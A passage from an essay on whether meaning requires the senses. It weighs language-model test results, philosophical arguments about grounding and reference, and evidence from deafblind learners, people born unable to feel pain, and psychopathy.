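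People got every answer right, while most text-only models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 averaged 52%, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B 45% and Anthropic's Claude 2 about 60%. A larger version of LLaMA 2 did no better than a smaller one, and extra examples made little difference. Training GPT-3.5 on a thousand examples of each task didn't significantly improve its results. The researchers concluded that models can't easily learn these things without sensing language as people do.

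But several of the tasks hardly need the senses. A text-only model normally receives "fast fast" as the same token or tokens twice in a row, and a full stop usually has its own token. Yet GPT-3.5 scored 50.5% on repeated words and 52.5% on punctuation. Neither missing senses nor tokens can explain these scores very well, and the models seem to have failed to infer the rule.

One model's reasoning shows how this could happen. The model had to sort the sentence "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella", followed by a full stop, and the correct group depended only on the full stop. It wrote about the peacefulness of parks and the protection that umbrellas give, then chose the wrong group. It tried to sort by meaning because texts usually differ in meaning. Asking models to reason step by step generally lowered their scores.

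The researchers kept the rules secret so that a model couldn't solve a task from facts it had memorised, such as that "elephant" starts with E and that E is a vowel. They therefore accept that the models knew such facts. But these models couldn't notice that the facts mattered without being told, as people do at a glance.

Tokens explain models' trouble with tasks that depend on the letters inside a word better than missing senses do. If a model receives "adventurously" as one or two code numbers, it can identify the "ly" ending only from what it learned in training. A deafblind person who reads braille has an advantage here because her fingers pass over every letter. A developer could give a text-only model the same advantage by feeding it single letters, without adding a sense.

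Rhyme is the task that most clearly depends on a sense, yet Claude 2 scored 77.5% on it, its best result on any of the ten tasks. This is almost the opposite of what the paper's argument predicts. Claude 2 had apparently learned a fair amount about rhyme from text alone. The other text-only models did little better than chance on rhyme, as they did on nearly everything else.

Two later models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, did much better overall, averaging about 76% and 75%. GPT-4o got 94% of the palindromes right. Both models are multimodal, but the researchers couldn't establish that images were the reason for the improvement. They also tested LLaVA 34B, which can take in images, and the text-only model it was built from. LLaVA scored only 55%, while the text-only model scored 31% overall, far worse than guessing, and 4% on palindromes. Because the task was a choice between two groups, scores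 that low suggest that the text-only model often failed to give a usable answer. The researchers attributed LLaVA's higher score to following instructions better.

Most of the failures on the H-Test therefore seem to be due to the models' weakness, made worse in some tasks by tokenization. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what a text-only model from 2026 can do.

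The researchers added a harder set of questions about the shapes of letters. One is what a Z looks like after a quarter turn, and the answer is an N. The code number for Z doesn't indicate its shape, so these questions are a fairer test of what a model misses by never seeing letters. Most models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, although GPT-4o did about 15 points better than GPT-3.5. Laura Bridgman could have found the answer by touch, by turning one of her metal letters in her hand.

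But a model can also learn a shape from a description. The model in the H example correctly described the letter as two upright lines of equal length joined by a centred horizontal one, then wrongly said that its halves don't match when it is folded along its horizontal axis. The description is enough to work out that the top half will land exactly on the bottom half, so the model's mistake was in its reasoning. A better reasoner could have got the answer right without ever having seen or touched an H.

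## Which arguments that meaning needs the senses survive

Even if a text-only model could work out from a description that an H is symmetric, someone could still deny that its words mean anything. People who do usually rely on arguments that don't depend on test scores, and experts are divided about whether those arguments work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

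### The words a learner can't get from a dictionary

Harnad's argument grew out of his example of the Chinese dictionary.

1. A learner can understand a definition only if she already knows what the words in it stand for.
2. She can't have learned all those words from other definitions, because she had to start somewhere.
3. The only other way to learn what a word stands for is to sense things and act on them.
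4. So a learner that has never sensed or acted doesn't know what any word stands for.

Harnad imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. She has to learn by trial and error which features mark the safe ones. She could then tell another castaway this in a sentence, but he would understand her only if he already knew the words for those features. He might have learned some of those words from descriptions, but Harnad argues that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down".

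*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains Harnad's 1990 view that the senses give a learner copies of how things look, sound or feel, from which she picks out the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The names of these kinds form a basic vocabulary, and she can build the rest of the language by combining them. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn what a zebra is without encountering one.

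Harnad and his colleagues later calculated how small this vocabulary could be. Suppose a dictionary defines "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big" and "huge" as "very big". If we leave aside "not" and "very" as grammatical words, a learner who knows "big" can learn the other two from their definitions. Knowing "small" would work equally well, but knowing "huge" wouldn't help, because no definition uses it. In real dictionaries, about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others. Many different sets of this size would work, and all of them come from the same tenth or so of the dictionary.

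He warns against treating these 1,000 words as a child's first vocabulary. Lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, and children learn to deal with many kinds of things before they can name any of them.

The deafblind record fits most of this argument well. Keller started with words for things she could hold, eat or do, and built on them with descriptions. But she and the other pupils could all sense and act, so their cases don't test the premise that a learner has to start with such words.

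Harnad concludes that a language model has no grounding. He calls its words "parasitic" on the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words depend on its compilers. Yet he admits that he can't explain why such models do so well. One of his guesses is that patterns across an enormous body of text may resemble the world it describes, even though single words don't. If so, a model has more information about the world than the learner with the dictionary. Training also adjusts the vectors for all the model's words together, while the learner looks words up one at a time. The relations among thousands of words may determine more about what they mean than any one definition could.

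### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) aimed the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) at language models. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or a signer's hand movements, and "meaning" for the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand "Open the window!", a listener has to work out from the words that the speaker wants a window opened.

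1. Meaning connects forms with something outside language.
2. A text-only model receives only forms.
3. Nobody can learn how two things are connected from evidence about just one of them.
4. So a text-only model can't learn meaning.

They illustrate this with two English speakers on separate desert islands who chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, pretending to be the other. It can manage small talk, but when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help.

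Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do much better. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and said they would expect a superintelligent octopus to do so too. Bender and Koller were wrong to argue that more text wouldn't help, on the grounds that people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A model that has learned how people write about ropes, levers and bears doesn't need a stored reply for every emergency.

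They could accept this and still insist that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, since it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But a woman born blind can't pick out the red shirt in a pile either, and she may still know why stop signs are red. So a speaker who can't pick out a thing may still know something about what its name means. Her case supports the octopus only to a limited extent, though, because she can pick out the shirts, while the octopus can't pick out anything the islanders talk about.

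The argument also depends on what we count as meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression has in every context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate by using it. A model with no intentions might learn a good deal of linguistic meaning even if it learned nothing about what speakers intend. Bender and Koller argue that linguistic meaning also connects words with things outside language, so a model can't learn it from text either. Their case then rests on the premise that no one can learn this connection from words alone.

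They support it with studies of children. Toddlers learn the name of a thing from someone who is attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Sullivan's work with Keller at the pump fits these findings, although the two shared attention through their hands. The studies are good evidence about small children, but weaker evidence about a learner that receives far more language than any child does.

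### What mathematics can prove about learning from text

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that is trained on all public Java code but is never shown what any program does when it runs. They argue that it couldn't learn to run a program. Critics replied that programmers write tests into their code, such as "assert x == 3", which checks that x equals 3. Since programmers expect their tests to pass, these lines are clues to what the code does.

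In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out what a perfect learner could learn from such clues. Their learner can ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a particular context, and it always gets the right answer. It then has to build a representation of each expression from the answers, and it succeeds if these representations are enough to tell, in every context, whether two expressions have the same value.

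Merrill and his colleagues proved that the learner can succeed if each expression always has the same value. In a language of sums, "2+6" equals 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, until it finds one equal to "2+6". It stops at "8" and uses that string's place in the order to represent "2+6". It also stops at "8" for "5+3", so the two sums get the same representation.

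They also proved that the learner can fail if an expression's value depends on its context. They constructed a family of programming languages, each with its own secret number *M*. Programs in these languages check whether some number *n* is less than *M*. Suppose the learner tests *n* = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the check is true each time. *M* could be infinite, which would make the check true for every *n*, or it could be 1,001, which would make the check false once *n* reaches 1,001. However many values the learner tries, an *M* just above the largest of them would give the same results as an infinite *M*, so no learner can succeed with every language in the family.

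This proof requires the learner to be right in every context, however large the numbers. If *n* could be at most a million, 20 questions would be enough, because each could halve the range of possible values for *M*. A learner that could run the programs and watch the results would also fail when *n* has no limit, since each run tests only one value of *n*. The theorem therefore seems to be more about the limits of finite evidence than about any need for senses. Merrill and colleagues say that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", though they expect English to be harder to learn in this way than code.

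Their positive result doesn't prove that text is enough either. The learner finds that "2+6" and "8" have the same value, but it could do this without linking "8" to the number of arms an octopus has.

### Mary and the colour red

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her whole life in a black and white room and has never seen it. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* uses her story to argue that text-only models have a similar gap in their knowledge.

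1. Mary knows every fact about colour vision that anyone can put into words.
2. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns something new.
3. So some knowledge of colour depends on seeing it.

Some philosophers reply that Mary gains an ability, such as recognising or picturing red, rather than a new fact. The difference matters little for the meaning of "red", because on either view she, like people born blind, lacked something that sighted speakers have.

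But Mary's story doesn't support the claim that "red" means nothing to someone who hasn't seen it. She learned a great deal about colour from books, which she couldn't have done if colour words had meant nothing to her. Her story also gives no reason to think that she lacks anything when she uses words like "seven" or "because".

Many of the gaps in blind people's knowledge, unlike Mary's, could be filled by telling them the missing fact. Some blind people don't know that bananas are yellow, for instance, but Mary would have known that before she left the room. Likewise, if more text could correct a text-only model's mistakes about colour, those mistakes are poor evidence of a gap like hers.

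Mary also differs from a text-only model in what she has sensed. She has seen shapes and shades of grey and handled her books, and she knows what it is like to see something for the first time, so her story can't show what the books would mean to a reader who had never sensed anything.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject an assumption they find in the octopus story, that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Justice" means something although nobody can point to what it refers to, and so does "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but the names had different meanings for ancient astronomers, who didn't know this.

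They think that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role. Their main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps that are made of glass, too small to see, larger than a house, or made out of scent by intelligent ants. We would recognise all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. If people started paying in a new way, such as by credit card, we would know at once that they could buy stamps that way too.

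A learner can find these relations in text because the people who wrote it had the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Gravity produces those movements, though physicists never observe it directly. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It was given no data on zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

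Blind people learn what verbs such as "peek" and "sparkle" mean from how others use them, which supports this account. People with the same senses also associate different things with the same word. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who mostly assumed that everyone else shared theirs. If people can still talk about penguins, successful conversation can't require everyone to have the same private idea of one.

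Conceptual role is less convincing as a complete account of meaning. The role of "stamp" depends on paying, attaching and delivering, which people learned about by doing them. Harnad could accept the example and say that it shows how people learn more words once they have a basic vocabulary. Piantadosi and Hill themselves accept that reference is part of some words' meanings and that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", but they deny that it lacks the whole meaning.

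### Matching four words to four colours

How much can a learner work out about what words stand for from the relations among them? Suppose she has four colour words and can see four colours, but doesn't know which word names which colour. She knows from a large body of text how far apart the words are in meaning, and she can see how far apart the colours are. A matching of words to colours fits if every two words are as far apart as the colours they are matched with.

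The first word could go with any of the four colours, the next with any of the remaining three, and so on, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible matchings. If all the colours are equally far from one another, and so are the words, then all 24 matchings fit and she can't use the distances to choose between them. Now suppose that all six distances are different.

| Pair of colours | Distance |
|---|---|
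| Red and orange | 1 |
| Orange and yellow | 2 |
| Red and yellow | 3 |
| Red and blue | 4 |
| Orange and blue | 5 |
| Yellow and blue | 7 |

She can find the only matching that fits without anyone pointing at anything. The two words that are 1 apart must mean red and orange, though she can't yet tell which is which. The two that are 2 apart must mean orange and yellow, so the word in both pairs must mean orange. The other word in the first pair then means red, the other word in the second means yellow, and the word left over means blue.

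Most real cases will fall somewhere between these extremes. If red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around a colour wheel, 8 matchings fit, because she can turn the wheel to four positions and flip it over in each. Showing her which word means red leaves 2 matchings, and also showing her which word means yellow leaves only 1. A learner who is shown what a few words mean might therefore work out many others from how they are related. Harnad's figure of 1,000 assumes she has only definitions to work from, so it may be higher than a learner with richer evidence needs.

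Something like this works with real languages. Piantadosi and Hill report that researchers can line up the word vectors of two languages and translate between them without telling the program which words mean the same. Bender and Koller knew of this work and conceded that if such translation became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, it would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

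But both sides of that match are text. The learner in the example could see the colours, while a text-only model has only the words and the distances between them. Those distances fit other things equally well. The notes C, D, E flat and G are exactly as far apart on a piano, counting the black keys, as yellow, orange, red and blue are in the table. A learner with only the distances couldn't tell whether the words were about colours or notes.

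More text would rule out the notes, since people write that tomatoes turn red and nobody writes that they turn E flat. But it can't rule out every alternative, because of a general objection the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928. We can take a spoon, a cup, a key and a doll, and declare that the spoon and the cup are 1 apart, the cup and the key 2 apart, and so on through the table of distances. This relation is artificial, but it has the same structure as the colours. We can do the same with any four things, or any forty thousand. So if all we know is that some relation with this structure exists, we know hardly more than how many things it relates.

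Saying that the distances measure how different things look doesn't exclude the spoon and the doll, because a learner that has only structure can't tell what "look" stands for either. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that structure alone can't give words their reference, because matching structures are too easy to find. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose whole meaning may lie in how they connect other expressions.

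### What connects "red" with red

The usual answer to Newman's objection is that history determines which relation the words are about. The word "red" has its place among other English words because people looked at red things and talked about them. That history rules out artificial relations, such as an arbitrary ordering of spoons and dolls. The words have this history even if a learner can't discover it from the structure of the text.

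Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why that might be enough for reference. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved that. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false, but it is still about Peano. Luke's only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so his beliefs can't be what connects the name to Peano. The name is connected to Peano through the people who passed it on. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

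They also use the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points to an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, so her word "beech" still refers to beeches. This is partly because she relies on experts who can tell the trees apart.

People born blind are real examples of this. Locke's imaginary blind man thinks that "yellow" is how a marigold feels, but his statement that marigolds are yellow is still true. He is in Luke's position with every colour word. So a person can refer to a thing without having sensed it or even having a correct idea of it.

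However, the early lessons of deafblind pupils show that the right history isn't enough by itself. When Caswell first copied the letters for "key", his finger movements had the same kind of history as Luke's "Peano", but it would be odd to say that he was referring to keys, because he didn't yet know that he was using a word. Luke knows that "Peano" is a name and takes part in a community that uses it.

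Mandelkern and Linzen recognise that something like this matters. They think the main question is whether a language model belongs to our linguistic community, and they don't claim to settle it. A model converses in ordinary ways and can draw the inferences other speakers draw, which supports counting it as a member. Caswell could do neither when he was copying letters. Mandelkern and Linzen also argue only about whether a model's words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

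Coelho Mollo and Millière propose another condition. For a state to be about the world, it must be able to misrepresent the world, and for that it needs a function it can fail to perform. Some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the world when they fire and no edge is there. A model that only predicts the next token can fail at prediction, but that isn't a failure to describe the world. If developers then train it on people's ratings of whether its answers are true, it may acquire the function of stating facts. It could then be wrong about uranium without ever having sensed it, as most people can.

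The raters can reward only what they believe is true, though. If they share a mistake, the training will reward the model for repeating it. It is therefore unclear whether the model acquires the function of saying what is true, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires, or of saying what raters will approve.

They also use a thought experiment to separate reference from sensory data. Imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do. Engineers train a network on these recordings to predict the next few seconds, as a language model predicts the next token. The network would connect the word "dog" with sights, sounds and the feel of fur, but only through records of people meeting dogs. If it can refer to dogs through those records, it is hard to see why a text-only model couldn't refer to them through written records, which contain less information but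 also come from people who met dogs.

Yetman (2025) takes this thought further in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*. Perception begins when an animal picks up a signal from its surroundings, such as light, pressure waves or chemicals in the air. He argues that human writing carries enough information about the world to be such a signal, and that recent language models can pick it up. He concludes that symbols can be grounded without pictures or sound, but not that the models perceive anything.

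Writing carries information about the world, but that information is filtered by what people think is worth mentioning. The light an elephant reflects depends on its colour whether or not anyone finds the colour interesting, but people rarely mention that elephants are grey, as Ostarek and colleagues found. A text-only model also can't look at an elephant to check. These are reasons to expect gaps and errors in what the model learns, but vision has gaps and errors too, so they don't show that the model's words have no connection with elephants.

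### A thinker with no senses at all

Chalmers argues directly that thinking doesn't require sensing.

1. We can coherently imagine a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything.
2. What we can coherently imagine is possible, unless we have a particular reason to think otherwise.
3. We have no such reason here.
4. So thinking doesn't require the capacity to sense.

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, in which a man comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still be aware that he existed. But the man would be able to see and feel if someone uncovered his eyes or moved his arms. Chalmers needs what he calls a pure thinker, a being that lacks even these unused abilities.

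He suggests starting with a pure thinker that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It could also think that it exists, that something causes its thoughts, and that the world contains quantities related by certain laws. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water, because nothing would connect it with them. If it received sentences about Obama, though, it could come to think about him, as most of us did from the news. Text would also let it understand "red" about as well as Mary did in her room.

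Whether we accept this depends mostly on how far we trust imagination. Before anyone knew what water was made of, people could have imagined water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. Thinking might likewise depend on sensing in some way nobody has discovered. Chalmers accepts this possibility and says his arguments are far from conclusive. He answers that research on human concepts gives more support to the view that *some* concepts depend on the senses than to the view that all of them do.

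His argument puts the burden of proof on those who say that all thought needs the senses. It doesn't show that any language model thinks, and he doesn't claim it does. A model might fail to think for reasons unrelated to its lack of senses.

### Verdicts on the five claims

Keller, Bridgman and the Tadoma users understood and used language for decades with almost no use of sight or hearing, which refutes the claim that meaning needs either sense. A weaker claim, that a person must have had sight or hearing at some time to understand language, is also unlikely to be true. The evidence against it is thinner and comes mainly from Marie Heurtin and from children born deafblind who learned some language by touch.

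The claim that meaning needs *some* sensing and acting survives, because no human case tests a learner with no senses. Every person in the record had touch, movement and a body that could be hungry or cold, and each learned some words by connecting them with things they could feel. Their success fits both Harnad's view that language has to start from the senses and Chalmers's view that it doesn't. The success of text-only models can't settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about whether those models' words mean anything. If Yetman is right that text can serve as a signal from the world, a model might meet a loose version of the requirement by reading.

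Blind people know what colours are for, which kinds of things share a colour and how a glance differs from a stare. They can't recognise red or know how it looks. The claim that sensory words need the senses therefore survives only for that part of a colour word's meaning. Blind and deafblind people's language learning is weaker evidence about words such as "warm", "heavy" and "hungry", because they feel warmth, weight and hunger themselves. A text-only model has to get the whole meaning of these words from text, which no blind or deafblind person has ever had to do.

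The claim that meaning needs shared activity with other speakers also survives. Every pupil had a teacher or family who did things with them, and progress often began when the pupil had a reason to tell someone something. That makes it very plausible that children need other people to learn a first language. But the record includes no child who learned language alone, so we can't tell from it whether every possible learner needs shared activity, or whether reading what a community has written could replace it.

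The deafblind cases are no evidence for or against the claim that meaning needs conscious experience, because all these people were conscious. Harnad, who stresses what understanding feels like, admits that nobody can explain what the feeling adds to a person's ability to use and act on a sentence. He says that even a robot that could say and do everything a person can would leave this unexplained.

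## People who understand pain or morality without the usual feelings

Bridgman and Keller learned words such as "kind", "sorry" and "wrong" without sight or hearing, but both girls felt pain, hunger and fear, loved some people and lost their tempers with others. Their cases don't show whether someone who had never had such feelings could learn what these words mean. People who have never felt pain, and people who feel little guilt or sympathy, provide a closer test.

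A person can grasp a value in one way and not in another. Value knowledge is the ability to say correctly what people value and how they would judge a case. Value application is using that knowledge correctly in unfamiliar cases, and value motivation is being moved to act by those values. For example, a boy may know that stealing is wrong but not realise that keeping a purse he found is stealing. His sister may realise this and keep the purse anyway.

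### Howe's experiment on Bridgman's moral sense

Howe hoped to learn from Bridgman which moral and religious ideas a child has before anyone teaches her any. He wanted to prove that children are naturally good, according to the Disability History Museum's introduction to Howe's *Fourteenth Annual Report* (1846). Calvinists, who were powerful in New England, held that children are born sinners.

Howe also expected Bridgman to become curious about God on her own. He believed in phrenology, the now-discredited theory that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain. Phrenologists thought the religious faculty developed last. According to the museum's introduction to his *Thirteenth Annual Report* (1845), he therefore decided to teach her nothing about religion until adolescence.

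His report for 1840 describes some of her early moral behaviour. When she found the matron with a headache, she spelled, "Smith head sick—Laura sorry." Another time she slid off the end of a rocking horse on purpose, so that the two girls still on it fell. She laughed until she got hold of one of them and felt that the girl was hurt. Then she looked shocked, stroked them both and spelled "wrong".

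She certainly seems to have been sorry, but it is hard to know how much she meant by "wrong". When her teacher reminded her that year that a friend, Tenny, had no wife and asked what he was, expecting "bachelor", she answered that Tenny was wrong.

According to the same report, Bridgman looked after a helpless new pupil, abandoned her when she proved slow to learn, and then blamed her for every broken chair. Howe presents this as a sign that Bridgman could judge character, though a Calvinist might have seen it as evidence of innate sinfulness.

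Howe married in 1843 and went to Europe, returning late the following summer. Bridgman's teacher, Mary Swift, had orders to leave religious questions to him. In August 1844 Bridgman asked her what "crucified" meant, and Swift said it meant making a cross. Bridgman then produced a sentence about a girl who "crucifies the wires of her basket" and winds worsted on them. She had evidently been reading about the death of Christ without understanding it. Swift published her journal under her married name, Lamson, in *Life and Education of Laura Dewey Bridgman* (1878).

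By the time Howe came home, Bridgman had picked up religious ideas from other people, and he thought their "well-meant officiousness" had ruined his plan. *An Object of Peculiar Interest* (1992) notes that he did not blame Swift. The New Republic's *The Marble Cell* lists attendants, evangelising visitors and other blind pupils as the people who must have answered Bridgman's questions. Howe then put her in the care of a new teacher, Sarah Wight, and allowed only two or three chosen girls to visit her. He announced a book about her several times but never wrote it.

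The experiment would probably have failed even if everyone had kept quiet. Bridgman's moral training had certainly begun at home. Her parents had used taps and caresses to show approval, warning and anger long before Howe met her, according to a 2001 review of two biographies in The New York Review of Books. The review also reports that the biblical scholar John Kitto objected in 1848 that she had gathered many ideas through her eyes and ears before her illness. His objection matters more for language than for religion, because she fell ill at two and few children that age have ideas about God.

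Discipline became severe at Perkins. Howe and the teachers punished small faults, such as impatience, by withdrawing all contact. This terrified Bridgman, who depended on their hands for conversation, and she began to examine her conscience constantly. Because Howe had helped to produce this habit, he could hardly treat it as the natural growth of a moral sense.

It is also unclear what result would have proved him wrong. Teachers in Hartford tried a similar test on Julia Brace. They told her who had made various objects, then gave her minerals, fruit and flowers and said that nobody she knew had made these. They hoped she would ask who had, but she showed no interest. A believer in an inborn religious faculty could say that hers had not yet developed. If she had asked, a sceptic could have said she was looking for a cause, as she might for a broken cup.

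The introduction to Lamson's book supports this second explanation for Bridgman. Its writer interviewed her when she was in her thirties and concluded that she had arrived at Perkins with no idea of God or of death. Touching a corpse had horrified her because it was cold and stiff, not because she understood death. She had sometimes supposed that mysterious beings affected her life, and he thought she had inferred them by reasoning from effects to causes. This is weak evidence too, because she was recalling her early childhood after many years of religious teaching.

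### What Bridgman did with moral ideas

The teachers' journals are more useful as a record of how Bridgman applied the ideas they gave her. In July 1844 Swift read her a story in which one African tribe killed people from another. Bridgman had never heard of one man killing another and was horrified. When Swift told her about slavery in the American South, she asked whether the slaves came from the tribe in the story. Swift had thought Bridgman might object to keeping them as slaves, but Bridgman said nothing about it.

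Bridgman did better in a conversation that Howe recorded after his return. He explained that people look after cows for their milk, whereas God wants nothing from people. She asked how men know whether cows are willing to give their milk. Howe replied that they don't know and don't care. Probably nobody at Perkins had taught her to ask for a cow's consent, so she had apparently extended an idea about people to animals. She applied her values unevenly, as most people do, and she may have heard too little about slavery to see what was wrong with it.

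In November 1845 Bridgman asked Wight, "Why do I not do what my conscience tells me is right?" The next month she slapped Wight and admitted she had known it was wrong. When Wight waited for an apology, Bridgman said she had been praying for good thoughts, but Wight felt she was only repeating words. Later that day Bridgman threw her arms around Wight's neck and asked whether she had hurt her. Bridgman had the usual feelings but sometimes acted against them, as everyone does. To learn whether a person can know what is good or bad with hardly any of the usual motivation, we need to study people in whom those feelings are much weaker.

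### How Keller learned "think" and "love"

A teacher cannot put a thought or an affection into a pupil's hand. In chapter VI of her autobiography, which the American Foundation for the Blind has published online, Keller describes how she learned words for both.

Keller had brought Sullivan some violets, and Sullivan put an arm round her and spelled, "I love Helen." Keller asked what love was. Sullivan pointed to Keller's heart, which puzzled her because she then understood nothing she couldn't touch. She asked whether love was the sweetness of the flowers, then whether it was the warmth of the sun. Sullivan said no to both.

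A day or two later Keller was threading beads in a pattern and kept making mistakes. She stopped to work out what should come next. Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled "think", and Keller realised at once that the word named what was going on in her head.

This is close to what happened at the pump. Sullivan again gave Keller the word while Keller was having the experience, but this time Sullivan couldn't feel what she was naming and had to infer it from the way Keller paused over the beads. Keller could connect the word with her own thinking because she was thinking when Sullivan gave it to her.

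"Love" took more explanation. When the sun came out, Keller asked again whether that was love. Sullivan compared love to the clouds. You can't touch them, she said, but you feel the rain and know how glad the flowers are to have it. You can't touch love either, but you feel the sweetness it brings, and without it you wouldn't be happy or want to play. Keller writes that she then felt invisible lines stretching between her spirit and other people's.

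The definition describes love by its effects, which Keller could recognise because she had felt them. She says she disliked being kissed by anyone except her mother, so she already had the attachment and lacked only its name. Her wrong guesses, flowers and sunshine, were also good ones because both are pleasant, and she had understood that love was something pleasant before she knew what kind of thing it was.

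As in her account of the pump, Keller was describing a lesson from many years earlier, and she admits that Sullivan used simpler words than the ones she gives. The phrase "invisible lines" sounds like the adult writer. The story is still good evidence that a child can learn an abstract word without anything to touch, if she has the feeling it names. It doesn't show whether a learner who has never had the feeling could learn the word.

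### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, grow up unable to feel physical pain because the nerve fibres that should carry it are abnormal. They can burn a hand on a stove and not notice until they see or smell the burn. They are in roughly the same position with the word "pain" as people born blind are with the word "red", though they have the advantage of being able to watch how other people behave when hurt.

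Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well people born unable to feel pain understand it. They asked these patients and healthy people to judge other people's pain from different kinds of evidence.

| What participants judged | How patients compared with healthy people |
|---|---|
| Painful situations described in words | No difference in their ratings |
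| Faces showing pain | Very similar judgements |
| Films of injuries, with no visible or audible reaction | Lower ratings, which also varied more from patient to patient |

The patients also reacted to the filmed injuries with less distress of their own.

People who don't feel pain normally show good value knowledge, at least about pain, in their answers about the described situations. They could have learned from conversation that trapping a finger in a door hurts a lot, much as a blind person learns that stop signs are red. They could also have learned to read faces by seeing people wince and hearing them complain.

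The films were harder to judge because nobody in them winced or complained. A healthy viewer can imagine the blow landing on her own hand, while a patient has to work out how bad it would be. The patients judged the pain less well, so a missing feeling seems to have affected value application here, in the cases where a mistake could matter most, such as when an injured person can't cry out.

Some patients did much better than others. Those who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be greater, but healthy participants showed no such link. Perhaps healthy people can judge from their own memories of pain, while patients who lack those memories have to rely on general sympathy. Sympathy is itself a feeling, so these patients were not judging by reasoning alone.

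In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 healthy people as they watched injuries and pained faces. The British Psychological Society reports that seeing other people's pain activated the patients' insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex. These areas also respond when healthy people are in pain themselves. Many researchers had concluded from this that we understand another person's pain by simulating it with our own pain system, but these patients had no experience of pain to replay.

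The result counts against the simple version of that theory, but it doesn't show that the patients felt pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) mentions the suggestion that these areas respond to anything important, painful or not. It also notes that the patients used additional areas at the front of the brain, perhaps because they were reasoning about what the other person felt.

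*Pain suffering and the self* (2024) makes the stronger claim that people with this condition feel distress when they see pictures of bodily damage. Danziger's earlier results suggest that they do, but less than other people when the victim shows no reaction. The 2024 article also describes research on people born without a limb, who seem to understand pain in that limb by inference.

Patients with this condition have usually had many other bad experiences, such as fear, sickness, exhaustion or heartbreak, and they know what it is to want something to stop. When somebody tells them that pain is awful, they already understand "awful". A blind person has no other colours to compare with "red". The patients are therefore good evidence that a person can understand much about one bad feeling without having had it, but they are no evidence about someone who has never felt bad at all.

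### Knowing right from wrong without caring

Psychopathy is a personality pattern in which the missing feelings are more closely tied to morality. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* (2024) lists lack of guilt, shallow emotions, dishonesty and little insight into how one's behaviour affects others among the features of psychopathy. Psychologists usually measure it with a 20-item checklist developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare, whose threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40.

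Cima and colleagues (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record. In some, a person could save several lives only by physically harming someone, such as by pushing him in front of a train. In others, the harm was less direct. All three groups showed the same pattern of answers, judging direct harm less acceptable. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

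Their answers could show that they knew what people generally say about such cases, and the rest of the conclusion came mostly from how psychopaths behave. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) cites more direct evidence. In some studies, people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they *would* sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to say that doing so was right. They also found moral conflicts less unpleasant. If these answers are honest, their value knowledge is much like other people's but has less influence on what they would do. But the choices were imaginary, and people don't always predict their own behaviour well.

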